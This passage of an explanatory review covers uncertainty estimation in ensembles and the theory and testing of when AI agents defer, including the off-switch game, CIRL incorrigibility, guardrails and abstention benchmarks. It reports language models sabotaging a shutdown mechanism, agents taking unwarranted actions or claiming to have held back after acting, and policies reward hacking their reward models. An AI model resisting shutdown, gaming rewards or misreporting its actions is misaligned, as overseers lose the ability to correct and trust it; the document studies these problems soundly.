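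Models can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones, so a more direct test removes the most uncertain cases and measures accuracy on the rest. Averaged over every possible number of removals, the single network in the same benchmark was 92.7% accurate and the ensemble 93.5%. In *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 59 smaller datasets with up to ten classes each, using credal sets built from ensembles. Removing cases by the amount of chance in the predictions gave an average accuracy of 89.2%. The two measures of ignorance gave lower averages, 86.8% for the width of the credal set and 79.5% for the gap between its highest and lowest entropy, which Wang and colleagues used for CreDRO. Many mistakes probably come from cases that are hard even for a well-informed model, which would explain why estimated chance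 predicted mistakes better than estimated ignorance. González-García and colleagues point out that nobody can observe the true uncertainty, so all such tests are indirect.

For some kinds of network, ensemble members hardly disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that process connected data, such as readings from a system of roads. Members that started from different random weights made very similar predictions. Even when the data shifted in ways that increased their errors, combining the members improved a standard score by less than 3%.

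### More data

If disagreement measures ignorance that data can cure, it should fall as data accumulate. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, proved that for an ideal Bayesian it falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples, provided the true model is in the family. For two outcomes, the entropy-based measure of disagreement is approximately

(variance of the predicted probability) / (2*p*(1 − *p*)).

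A drone that estimates a single crash rate *p* from *n* flights has a variance of about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so its disagreement is about 1/(2*n*), whatever the crash rate. (This is in natural units; dividing by 0.69 gives bits.)

Evidential networks often fail this test. Their outputs resemble counts of crashes and arrivals, which should grow with the evidence. Manchingal, who proposes a rival method, reports that the ignorance implied by these counts often doesn't shrink as data accumulate. This can happen if training minimises the squared error averaged over the predicted distribution. That average equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the distribution, so once a network has the right mean, it can lower the average further only by reducing the variance. Counts of 20 crashes and 480 arrivals therefore give a lower average than 2 and 48, whether the network's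 records cover 50 flights or 50,000. To stop the counts from growing without limit, designers add a penalty on large ones, and the strength of the penalty then largely determines how ignorant the network appears.

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) summarises several analyses that reach this conclusion. The reported ignorance depends so heavily on the penalty that it can at most rank inputs, and it ranked them poorly in the benchmark. A different training loss of the same kind would not help. Viktor Bengs and colleagues showed that no loss rewards a network for estimating its own ignorance reliably, as reported in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025).

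Ensembles do not always follow the 1/*n* pattern either. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small language models of several sizes on increasing amounts of text. After an early phase, more text hardly changed how much the ensemble members disagreed. Disagreement depended more on model size and subject, and could be several times higher on chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary text.

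Another test is to use an uncertainty measure to choose which examples people label next. If the measure tracks what more data would fix, a model trained on those examples should learn quickly. On two tabular datasets, Hofman and colleagues found that most methods did no better than choosing at random. The best method was to label the examples on which the model's two most likely answers were closest in probability. Ensembles did better on photographs, mainly because an ensemble was more accurate to begin with. Hofman and colleagues caution that the weak results could be due to poor estimates rather than the idea itself.

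### Errors that every member shares

Suppose the drone's battery use, as a percentage, is the square of the wind speed in metres per second. A calm trip uses almost nothing and a trip in a wind of 10 m/s uses the whole battery, with random variation of about 5 points either way. Several engineers each collect records at wind speeds spread evenly from 0 to 10 m/s, and each fits a straight line. The best straight line is

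battery use = 10 × (wind speed) − 16.7,

which gives about 83% at 10 m/s.

| Records behind each line | Typical variation among the lines at 10 m/s | Error that all the lines share there |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 point | 17 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 17 points |

With more records, the lines converge on the wrong answer. Fitting a line also overestimates the random variation, at about 9 points instead of 5, because it counts the gap between the line and the curve as noise. If the engineers had all used the same records and varied only the random starting point, as in a deep ensemble, their lines would have been identical. A drone that waits when its models disagree would take off in a 10 m/s wind and run out of power.

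Jiménez and colleagues argue that this makes current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete". They divide a trained model's error into *variance*, which is how much its predictions would change with new data or another training run, and *bias*, which is how far the average of those predictions is from the truth. Every method they consider estimates some of the variance, but none can include the bias, because measuring it requires knowing the truth.

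Neural networks have this problem too, even though a large enough network can represent almost any curve. A network trained on limited data rarely finds the best curve it could represent, partly because engineers deliberately keep it from fitting its data too closely. Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on a curve that goes up and down more than seven times on the left and then flattens out. The data had almost no noise on the left and a lot on the right. All the networks missed the swings in much the same way, so the ensemble estimated considerable noise where there was almost none, and its networks disagreed little even though they were badly wrong.

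They also measured how much of the variance an ensemble captures. For comparison, they drew 20 datasets from the same source and trained 10 networks on each. An ensemble of 10 networks trained on one dataset captured the variance between training runs but not between datasets. The other methods they tested, including ones that resample the data, also underestimated the variance.

For language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split the avoidable error into a part that an ensemble can detect and a part that it can't. Combining the members' predictions removes the *visible* part of the average member's error and leaves the *invisible* part. If the drone's true crash rate is 4%, averaging its 2% and 6% models removes all their error, so all of it is visible. If the true rate is 15%, averaging removes only about 19% of the error, measured by relative entropy, and the other 81% is invisible.

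Across 72 comparisons of publicly available models, the invisible part fell faster than the visible part as models grew. In the Pythia family, a tenfold increase in size cut the visible part by about 37% and the invisible part by about 48%. In pairs of Qwen models, the cuts were about 24% and 47%. Disagreement should therefore reveal a growing share of larger language models' errors. The size of that share is less certain because it depends on how well a perfect model could predict text, which nobody knows exactly.

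The gain also depends on training the ensemble members separately from the start, which takes a lot of compute. When two models share the first half of their training, their disagreement is about 63% lower than that of separately trained models, and when they share the first 90%, it is about 82% lower. Many engineers save more compute by adding small trainable parts, called LoRA adapters, to one finished model. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this late in training, disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four.

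### What ensembles do estimate

Jain and Bates defend ensembles against the criticism that ensembles miss much of the variance. They trained ensembles on many reweighted versions of each dataset, which let them separate disagreement caused by training randomness from disagreement caused by the choice of data.

| Task | Training examples | Disagreement from data, as a share of that from training randomness |
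|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object | 50,000 | 11% |
| Photographs of 1,000 kinds of object | 1.28 million | 30% |
| Topics of news articles | 120,000 | 37% |
| Skin lesions, harmless or malignant | 900 | 66% |

An ordinary deep ensemble's estimate of the training part was accurate to within 2% to 16% on average. By these figures, an ensemble misses about a tenth of the variance on the small photographs and about two fifths on the skin lesions. The omission is therefore tolerable where data are plentiful but serious in a small medical dataset, where doctors would most want to know how uncertain the model is.

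This reply concerns only variance. Jain and Bates's proofs assume that the model family contains the true model, and they accept that this may not hold for neural networks. Their method would give the engineers who used straight lines an accurate estimate of how much the lines vary, but it would not reveal the 17-point error.

### Ensembles of reward models

Shared errors matter more when something searches for them. Companies often train language models with a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgments to score answers. Further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. In *reward hacking*, it earns high scores with answers that people don't want, such as repetitive or overlong ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a problem of deciding under misspecification. A reward model may fit the existing judgments well, but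 it also has to be reliable for the unusual answers that further training will produce.

To see how much an ensemble can help, suppose a language model produces 1,000 answers of equal quality and several reward models score each one. Each score contains an error shared by all the reward models and an error specific to that reward model. Both errors are normally distributed across answers, with a standard deviation of 1. Training favours the answer with the highest average score across the reward models.

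| Reward models | Average overrating of the winning answer | Part due to shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Five reward models reduce the overrating by about a fifth, and even an unlimited number would reduce it by at most about 30%. On average, the five models' scores differ no more for the winning answer than for any other, so a penalty for disagreement would not single it out.

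Experiments fit this picture. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues put their main finding in the title of a 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which summarises such experiments, ensembles resisted reward hacking better when their members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of learning from general text, than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles had some failures that every member shared.

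Other studies compared ways of building and using such ensembles. Thomas Coste and colleagues combined the members' scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two, which are more cautious, substantially reduced reward hacking, particularly when some of the human judgments were wrong. To save computation, some researchers let the members share one network and differ only in a final layer. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that ensembles of LoRA adapters worked better than these shared-network ensembles. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' measurements suggest that the members of both kinds would still differ from each other much less than separately pretrained models do.

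In theory, too, the mistakes its members share are what limit an ensemble. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), if the reward models are right on average, a language model trained on *n* of them approaches the best achievable result at a rate of 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the ensemble halves the bound on the shortfall. But reward models fine-tuned from one base model tend to make the same mistakes, and adding members doesn't remove those.

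Disagreement among the members of an ensemble may also be a poor guide to where a reward model is wrong. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that it was only weakly related to the errors of language reward models. Asking people to judge the answers with the most disagreement worked no better than asking them to judge random ones. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the members sharing a base model.

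*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) used three reward models to study language models that learn first from a fixed dataset and then from newly scored answers. It found that keeping a model closer to its starting behaviour in the first stage could make reward hacking worse, even though this caution is meant to make the second stage safer.

### Errors that only outside data can reveal

Whether an agent can detect an error by comparing its own models depends on where the error comes from.

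| Source of error | Can disagreement reveal it? | What else the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a situation | Often | More examples, to correct it |
| An input unlike the training data | Sometimes, if the models respond to it differently | A separate check for novelty |
| A bias that all the models share | No | Recorded outcomes to compare with the predictions |
| A cause that none of the models takes into account | No | A measurement of the cause, or repeated outcomes under the same conditions |
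| A change that leaves the input looking the same | No | Outcomes from after the change |

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes using recorded outcomes to test for *epistemic calibration*. Ordinary calibration checks whether the average prediction matches how often an event happens. Epistemic calibration also checks whether the spread among the models is as large as their errors. The test groups cases that received the same set of predictions from the models, then compares the variance of those predictions with their average squared distance from the observed frequency. The drone's two models predict a 2% and a 6% chance of a crash, so the variance is 4 squared percentage points. If 4% of the flights in the group crash, the average squared distance is also 4, and the drone passes. If 15% crash, the average squared distance is (13² + 9²)/2 = 125, and the drone fails. The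 excess of 121 is the square of the bias, the 11-point gap between the average prediction and the observed rate, which the models' disagreement did not reveal.

In Hoarau's experiments, Bayesian logistic regression, which separates classes with a straight boundary, was almost perfectly calibrated in this sense when a straight boundary was right. On features taken from photographs, where a straight boundary was wrong, it did worse than every other method designed to report a spread except random forests. The test becomes harder with large ensembles because few cases get the same combination of predictions from the members. Hoarau also proves that when a model passes, the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the average prediction, so passing doesn't make the spread a detector of bias.

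A model can even pass this test while making large errors that cancel out. Suppose the drone's models consider only wind, and a tenth of the days with a given wind also have ice. If 31% of flights crash on the icy days and 1% on the others, the overall rate is 4%. Models that all predict 4% are then calibrated in both senses, but the drone will fly in ice, where it loses 24 points a trip on average.

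Foglia and colleagues describe a way to detect such an error without knowing about ice. It requires two independent outcomes under exactly the same conditions, such as two drones that fly the same route at the same time. If the crash rate really were 4% every day, both drones would crash on 0.16% of days. With the hidden ice, both crash on

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.31² = 0.97%

of days, about six times as often. The difference, 0.0081, is the variance of the true crash rate among days that look the same to the models. Its square root is 9 percentage points, so the drone learns that its 4% is typically off by that much, though not on which days.

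Foglia and colleagues extend this idea from classification to numerical predictions. They train a model to predict pairs of outcomes for the same conditions and use the covariance between the two as the measure of ignorance. They tested the method on data from wind tunnels and acoustic experiments. With only one outcome for each set of conditions, the method gives the total uncertainty and can't separate ignorance from chance. Scientists often repeat measurements, but most training datasets have only one outcome per input.

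For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking the model for bias, either on data it wasn't trained on or with the help of experts, and treating its reported epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound. But a check on held-out data covers only the conditions in that data. If the drone company has no outcomes from flights in ice, neither Hoarau's test nor a second drone in clear weather can show how wrong its models are in ice.

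## Do agents that may be wrong stop, ask or defer?

Even if a drone can't tell that its models leave out ice, its operator may know about it. A drone that waits for approval could avoid an error that it could not detect using its own models. But a drone that maximizes expected value will wait only if it expects to gain by waiting, and several theorists have worked out when it would expect a gain.

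### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the choice as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

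Suppose the drone could save time by flying low over a neighbour's garden. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the operator approves of this, which would make the flight worth 10 points, and a 20% chance that the operator objects, which would make it worth −30. Flying at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average. If the drone waits, and the operator stops exactly the flights that are worth less than nothing, the drone can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. Waiting gains 6. In general, if *U* is the value of the action, a robot facing a human who never errs gains

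min { E[*U* | *U* > 0] Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] Pr(*U* < 0) }

by waiting instead of taking its next best option. This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The argument is the same as Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers a Bayesian's expected value, because the operator's decision tells the drone whether the flight is worth making. If lightning were as likely to trip the switch before a good flight as before a bad one, waiting would tell the drone nothing, and it would never do better than the best of its other options.

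Real operators make mistakes. The table adds an operator who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| Drone's probability that the operator approves | Fly at once | Wait, if the operator never errs | Wait, if the operator errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 95% | 8.0 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

With the fallible operator, the drone stops asking once its probability passes about 96%. Sometimes this is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also study a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

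σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*),

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, π′ is how quickly that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty and a more discerning human both favour waiting, while a strong expectation either way counts against it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later covered arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

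Keeping a robot artificially unsure makes it defer more but also makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions available.

The last rows of the table lead to the common objection that an agent no longer gains by deferring to people once it has learned all it can about what they want. This does little harm if the agent has learned correctly, because it does what people want anyway and may still have a reason to ask them when they know something about the world that it doesn't. The objection is more serious when none of the agent's hypotheses about people is right.

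For example, suppose the operator minds low flights only at weekends, but the drone considers only two hypotheses, that the operator never minds or always minds. Under either one, it expects the operator to make the wrong choice 10% of the time. It asks every day for ten weeks, and the operator allows 50 flights and stops 20. Each approval favours "never minds" by 9 to 1, and each refusal favours "always minds" by the same factor. The odds for "never minds" are then 9³⁰, or more than 10²⁸ to 1. The drone treats all 20 refusals as mistakes, stops asking, and flies over the garden every weekend. Although it has updated by Bayes's rule throughout, it has become almost certain of something false about what the operator wants.

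### A fault in the goal

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes agents that ignore people from the start. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a theory of agents that help a person while learning that person's goals. In one example, a risky action is worth 2 to the human in half of all games and −50 in the other half, and only the human knows which kind of game it is. A safe action is always worth 1. In one game out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the agent calculate that the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

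The faulty agent is still uncertain about the game, and it treats the human's instructions as evidence. But it rates the risky action above the safe one in both kinds of game, so no instruction can change its choice. In 5% of games the human loses 50 points as a result, which lowers the average by 2.5 points, more than the other games can make up. Carey then adds a shutdown button.

| Design | Can the human expect a gain? |
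|---|---|
| No button | No |
| A button that the agent may ignore | No |
| A button that the agent must obey | Yes, at least 0.9 |
| The same, but the agent can avoid places where the button works | No |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | No, because working agents shut down too |

Another repair gives the agent exactly as much utility for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the agent's utility, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit, such as reusing the button's parts.

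In Hansen and Marinacci's terms, the agent faces ambiguity about which game it is in, but it gives no weight to the possibility that its reward function is wrong. Only doubt about the reward function would have made it stop. Carey therefore argues for shutdown mechanisms that depend on one small, verified piece of code instead of a correct prior and reward function. He also discusses a check that Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed, in which an agent follows orders for a while and then tests how well its model predicts them. This check may miss other kinds of error, but it could expose the drone's mistake about weekends, since 20 refusals in 70 requests are far too many for an operator who never minds and errs 10% of the time.

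Proofs that such agents shut down need strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that the agent shuts down: its observations tell it what the human wants, it can shut down, the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and it knows everything the human has observed. An agent with a faulty reward function can fail the first condition without its own calculations revealing the failure.

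### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can ask a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe, to choose for it. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds a fraction β.
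2. It finds the plan with the best worst case among those models, as the maxmin rule does.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn. If that beats its own plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero, the mentor chooses.

Suppose the drone gives 75% weight to a model in which the probability of a crash is 2%, 20% to one in which it is 6%, and 5% to one in which it is 15%. With β = 0.9, it keeps the first two models, and flying is worth at least 3.4 points under both. With β = 0.96, it keeps all three, and flying is worth −6.5 points in the worst case.

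Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of it asking the mentor for help falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, so it could be the drone landing on the playground that is missing from its map.

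The proof compares the true model with a copy that makes the same predictions until the event happens, after which reward is zero forever. While the event has not happened, no evidence can separate the two models, so the copy's weight stays at a fixed fraction *c* of the true model's weight. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the copy on its list. Any plan that would cause the event then has a worst case of zero, and the agent either chooses another plan or asks. If the true model has a prior probability of *w*, the chance that this protection holds throughout the agent's life is at least

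1 − (1 − β) / (*cw*).

With *w* = 1% and *c* = 1/1,000, a 90% guarantee requires a β of 99.9999%. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first could raise *w*. At *w* = 50%, a β of 99.995% would be enough.

This partly answers the view that no list of models can suffice, because the agent avoids harms that nobody has named. But it assumes that the agent's list includes the true model. Cohen and Hutter can make that assumption almost harmless by listing every world that a computer program could simulate, but the agent is then impossible to run. Their performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get there. The agent also avoids every new event in the class, good or bad. A drone this pessimistic would be as unwilling to make the first emergency delivery to a hospital roof as the first landing on a playground, unless its mentor chose to do it, and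 the mentor can still cause a disaster.

But the agent does more than imitate the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other. No matter how high β is, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

### Bounding the chance of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an agent's proposed action if it could be too dangerous. The paper assumes that one of the agent's theories of the world is right, but that the agent doesn't know which. The average of the theories' danger estimates may be too low, but the highest estimate cannot be lower than the right theory's estimate.

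To keep far-fetched theories from blocking everything, the guardrail ranks theories from highest to lowest posterior weight and keeps each one only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. With the drone's weights of 75%, 20% and 5%, α = 0.1 keeps the first two theories and bounds the crash probability at 6%. With α = 0.04, the guardrail keeps all three and the bound rises to 15%. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory. If the true theory has a prior of one third and the designers accept a 5% chance of dropping it, α must be below about 1.7%.

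The guardrail was tested on an "exploding bandit" with ten arms, which blows up and ends the game if a reward is too high. Over 10,000 games, a low α prevented almost all explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. A high α let the agent play, but explosions were frequent. In between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. The proof gives a guarantee that the averaging guardrail lacks, but in this test the guarantee was useful only at settings where the agent could do very little.

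The guarantee also assumes that the true theory has a prior probability above zero. A drone with only the 2% and 6% models would report a bound of 6% on a route where 15% of flights crash. Bengio and colleagues list other open problems, including how to limit overcaution, how to estimate the posteriors, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the neural network that estimates the risk.

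### Keeping more than a best guess

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rebuild the off-switch game with a robot that learns from a person's recorded choices. They prove that when the person sometimes errs, the robot will defer only if it represents its uncertainty about what the person values. They ran 1,000 simulations in which each robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Robots that kept an approximate probability distribution sometimes did, and the type of approximation made little difference. If asking carries a penalty, the robot with a single estimate avoids asking even a person who never errs.

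The incomplete preferences in the title are those of a person who can't compare some options. People who judge language models' answers for training usually have to pick one of two, even if they can't compare them. They may then choose differently on different days. The robot treats this inconsistency as error, so it has less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say when they can't compare two options, and having the robot learn several scales of value instead of one.

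For shutdown, they propose giving the instruction absolute priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying it. ("Non-Archimedean" refers to values that differ by an infinite factor.) This removes the incentive to resist shutdown in order to finish the task, but the robot must still recognise the instruction and which of its actions would evade it. Uncertainty is also only a necessary condition in their theorem, and an agent that starts out uncertain can lose that uncertainty, as the drone whose model left out weekends did.

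### Language models that should not act

Current language-model agents don't calculate the value of waiting in this way, so researchers have to test how they behave. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models worked through a series of tasks after being warned that they would be shut down partway. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over a user's requests.

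Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents notice when a task should not go ahead. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and file management. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to carry out the first and wrong to carry out the second. Examples include missing information, contradictory instructions, a broken tool or records that disagree. An agent passes the second task if it refuses or asks for clarification without first taking the critical action. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and guessing would get at most 25%.

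Across 17 models, average accuracy was 80.6% on tasks the models should carry out and 59.1% on tasks they should leave alone. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.4% at abstaining and 90.5% at acting. The two models got 59.4% and 59.5% of pairs right, respectively, and no model did better. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained more accurately than older ones, by 13 and 22 points, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting and worse at abstaining than their predecessors. Developers have released stronger models since the test, and these trends give no firm basis for predicting how well those models abstain.

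The runs in which the agent should have abstained ended as follows.

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Held back without saying so | 17.8% |
| Took the action, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

(The first figure is slightly above 59.1% because that average gives equal weight to eight kinds of task.) Some agents cancelled a traveller's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated bank account did not have enough money. Agents were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only required a report.

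Agents did best when they lacked a tool they needed, getting 67% of those pairs right, and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted, getting 28% right. Of these cases, conflicting evidence is the closest to a sign that an agent's own model is wrong. When the problem appeared only during the work, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output in 74% of the failures, so finding the evidence was often easier for these agents than acting on it. However, the benchmark mostly tests whether an agent notices a flaw in the task. The drone faces a harder case when the task looks normal and the flaw is in the drone's own model.

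### Invented evidence

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models to forecast events that are close to coin tosses, such as whether a cryptocurrency would be worth more in 30 days. A model could give a probability, search the web, or say that the outcome was unpredictable. On 40 questions about share prices, models gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators.

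A further experiment on 24 cryptocurrency cases tested whether the information in the panel caused the change.

| What the model saw | Share of answers that gave a forecast |
|---|---|
| A few real figures | 24.5% |
| A full panel of real figures | 37.6% |
| A full panel taken from other dates | 36.8% |

Figures from the wrong dates had as much effect as the right ones, so the panel's appearance probably mattered more than its content. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect, rising from 1.4% with a few figures to 40.3% with either full panel. Of the other models, three nearly always gave a forecast and four never did, though one of those four mostly produced unreadable output.

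Giving a forecast was less clearly a mistake. A Bayesian who thinks a price is equally likely to rise or fall can say "50%" without claiming to know which it will do. In the set of 40 questions, 54.0% of answers with the full panel gave a forecast, but only 7.5% gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. The forecasts were still worse than answering 50% every time, with an average squared error of 0.281 compared with 0.250.

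The models could often recognise the problem when asked. They called a question unpredictable 90% of the time when told to judge first whether it could be answered, and then made a forecast in only 0.4% of those cases. A paragraph asking for this judgment cut the forecast rate with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of the same length to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%.

Language models also strongly prefer known odds in urn choices like Ellsberg's. This does not show that they are aware of errors in their own models, because they could simply be responding to the wording. The unknown odds are labelled as unknown in the urn's description, and the models were probably trained on many discussions of the puzzle. Similarly, Aggarwal found that models handled a coin explicitly labelled as fair almost perfectly, but often gave forecasts for prices that were about as unpredictable.

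### What models know about their own accuracy

A language model can report how confident it is, and an agent could use that number to decide when to ask. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested whether training makes the number reliable. They had ten fairly small open models predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. Before training, the correlation between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.04. After training, it was 0.73 on topics kept out of the training data.

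The improvement had two sources. On questions close to the training data, the models had learned to predict their accuracy. Elsewhere, they mostly predicted their *consistency*, which is how strongly they favour one answer, whether or not it is right. Yax and colleagues measure consistency as

1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities) / log(number of options).

Suppose a model gives a 97% probability to one wrong answer out of four and 1% to each of the others, including the right one. Its consistency is 88% and its accuracy is 1%. An agent that relied on consistency would go ahead confidently. In one model trained on medical questions from some specialties and tested on questions from others, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test topics were much closer to the training topics, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency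 and 0.99 with accuracy.

A model's consistency is usually a fair guide to whether its answers are right, because a competent model tends to favour right answers. It fails when the model keeps repeating the same mistake, just as agreement fails in an ensemble whose members share an error. The models learned to predict their consistency early in training, and this carried over to new subjects, but they learned to predict their accuracy later and only for questions like those they had practised on. The largest model had about 14 billion parameters, and none could reason before answering, so a much larger model might learn something more general.

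*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from untrained confidence reports on 100 trivia questions. When a right and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 96% of the time for one model and 94% for the other. Checking whether three further attempts agreed with the first answer was much less reliable, at 77% and 79%. All the attempts agreed on the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These percentages are rough because there were so few errors. The confidence reports also depended on how the request was worded. If an agent acted only above 80% confidence, an equivalent wording would have reversed 4% to 9% of its decisions.

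### Rewarding "I don't know"

Models answer when they should not partly because tests and training often give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine.

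Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, examined TruthRL, which trains models by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Retraining with different rewards for abstaining hardly changed how often the model answered, although the reward should affect this. Other researchers have found that such models tend to settle into a narrow, cautious range.

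A model can make fewer errors just by answering fewer questions. One that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right makes fewer errors than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, but the second might do equally well on its most confident 5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared methods at the same answer rate. TruthRL made fewer errors than the original, untrained model with its least confident answers withheld. But when the original model used a good measure of confidence, it was almost as good as TruthRL at choosing what to withhold. The original model would have got about 84% of the questions that TruthRL declined wrong, and about 85% of those it declined itself. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from having learned to answer more questions correctly.

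Their alternative trains a model only to be accurate and uses a separate confidence estimate, with an adjustable threshold, to decide when to abstain. At equal answer rates, its error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention methods. Adjusting the threshold also lets the same agent answer a trivia question at 60% confidence but refuse to send a payment at 99%. However, the tests used factual questions whose answers the trainers could check. The findings of Yax and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a confidence estimate fitted to such questions would catch confident errors in an unfamiliar subject.

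Aggarwal trained a model with 3 billion parameters to decline unpredictable questions, using 540 invented cases that were mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The trained model gave no forecasts on the original 40 share-price questions, and its tendency to decline largely carried over to questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather. But this tendency disappeared when the required output format left no room for reasoning. In one such test, a version of the model answered all 48 unpredictable questions.

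### Handing over to a stronger model

An agent can also pass a doubtful decision to a more capable model. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model proposes each action, and an expensive one takes over if the probabilities the cheap model gave to the words of its proposal suggest too much uncertainty. The method uses practice runs to set the uncertainty threshold so that the expensive model makes a chosen number of decisions per task. On simulated household tasks and grid mazes, passing about 15% of decisions to the expensive model could match the results of using it throughout.

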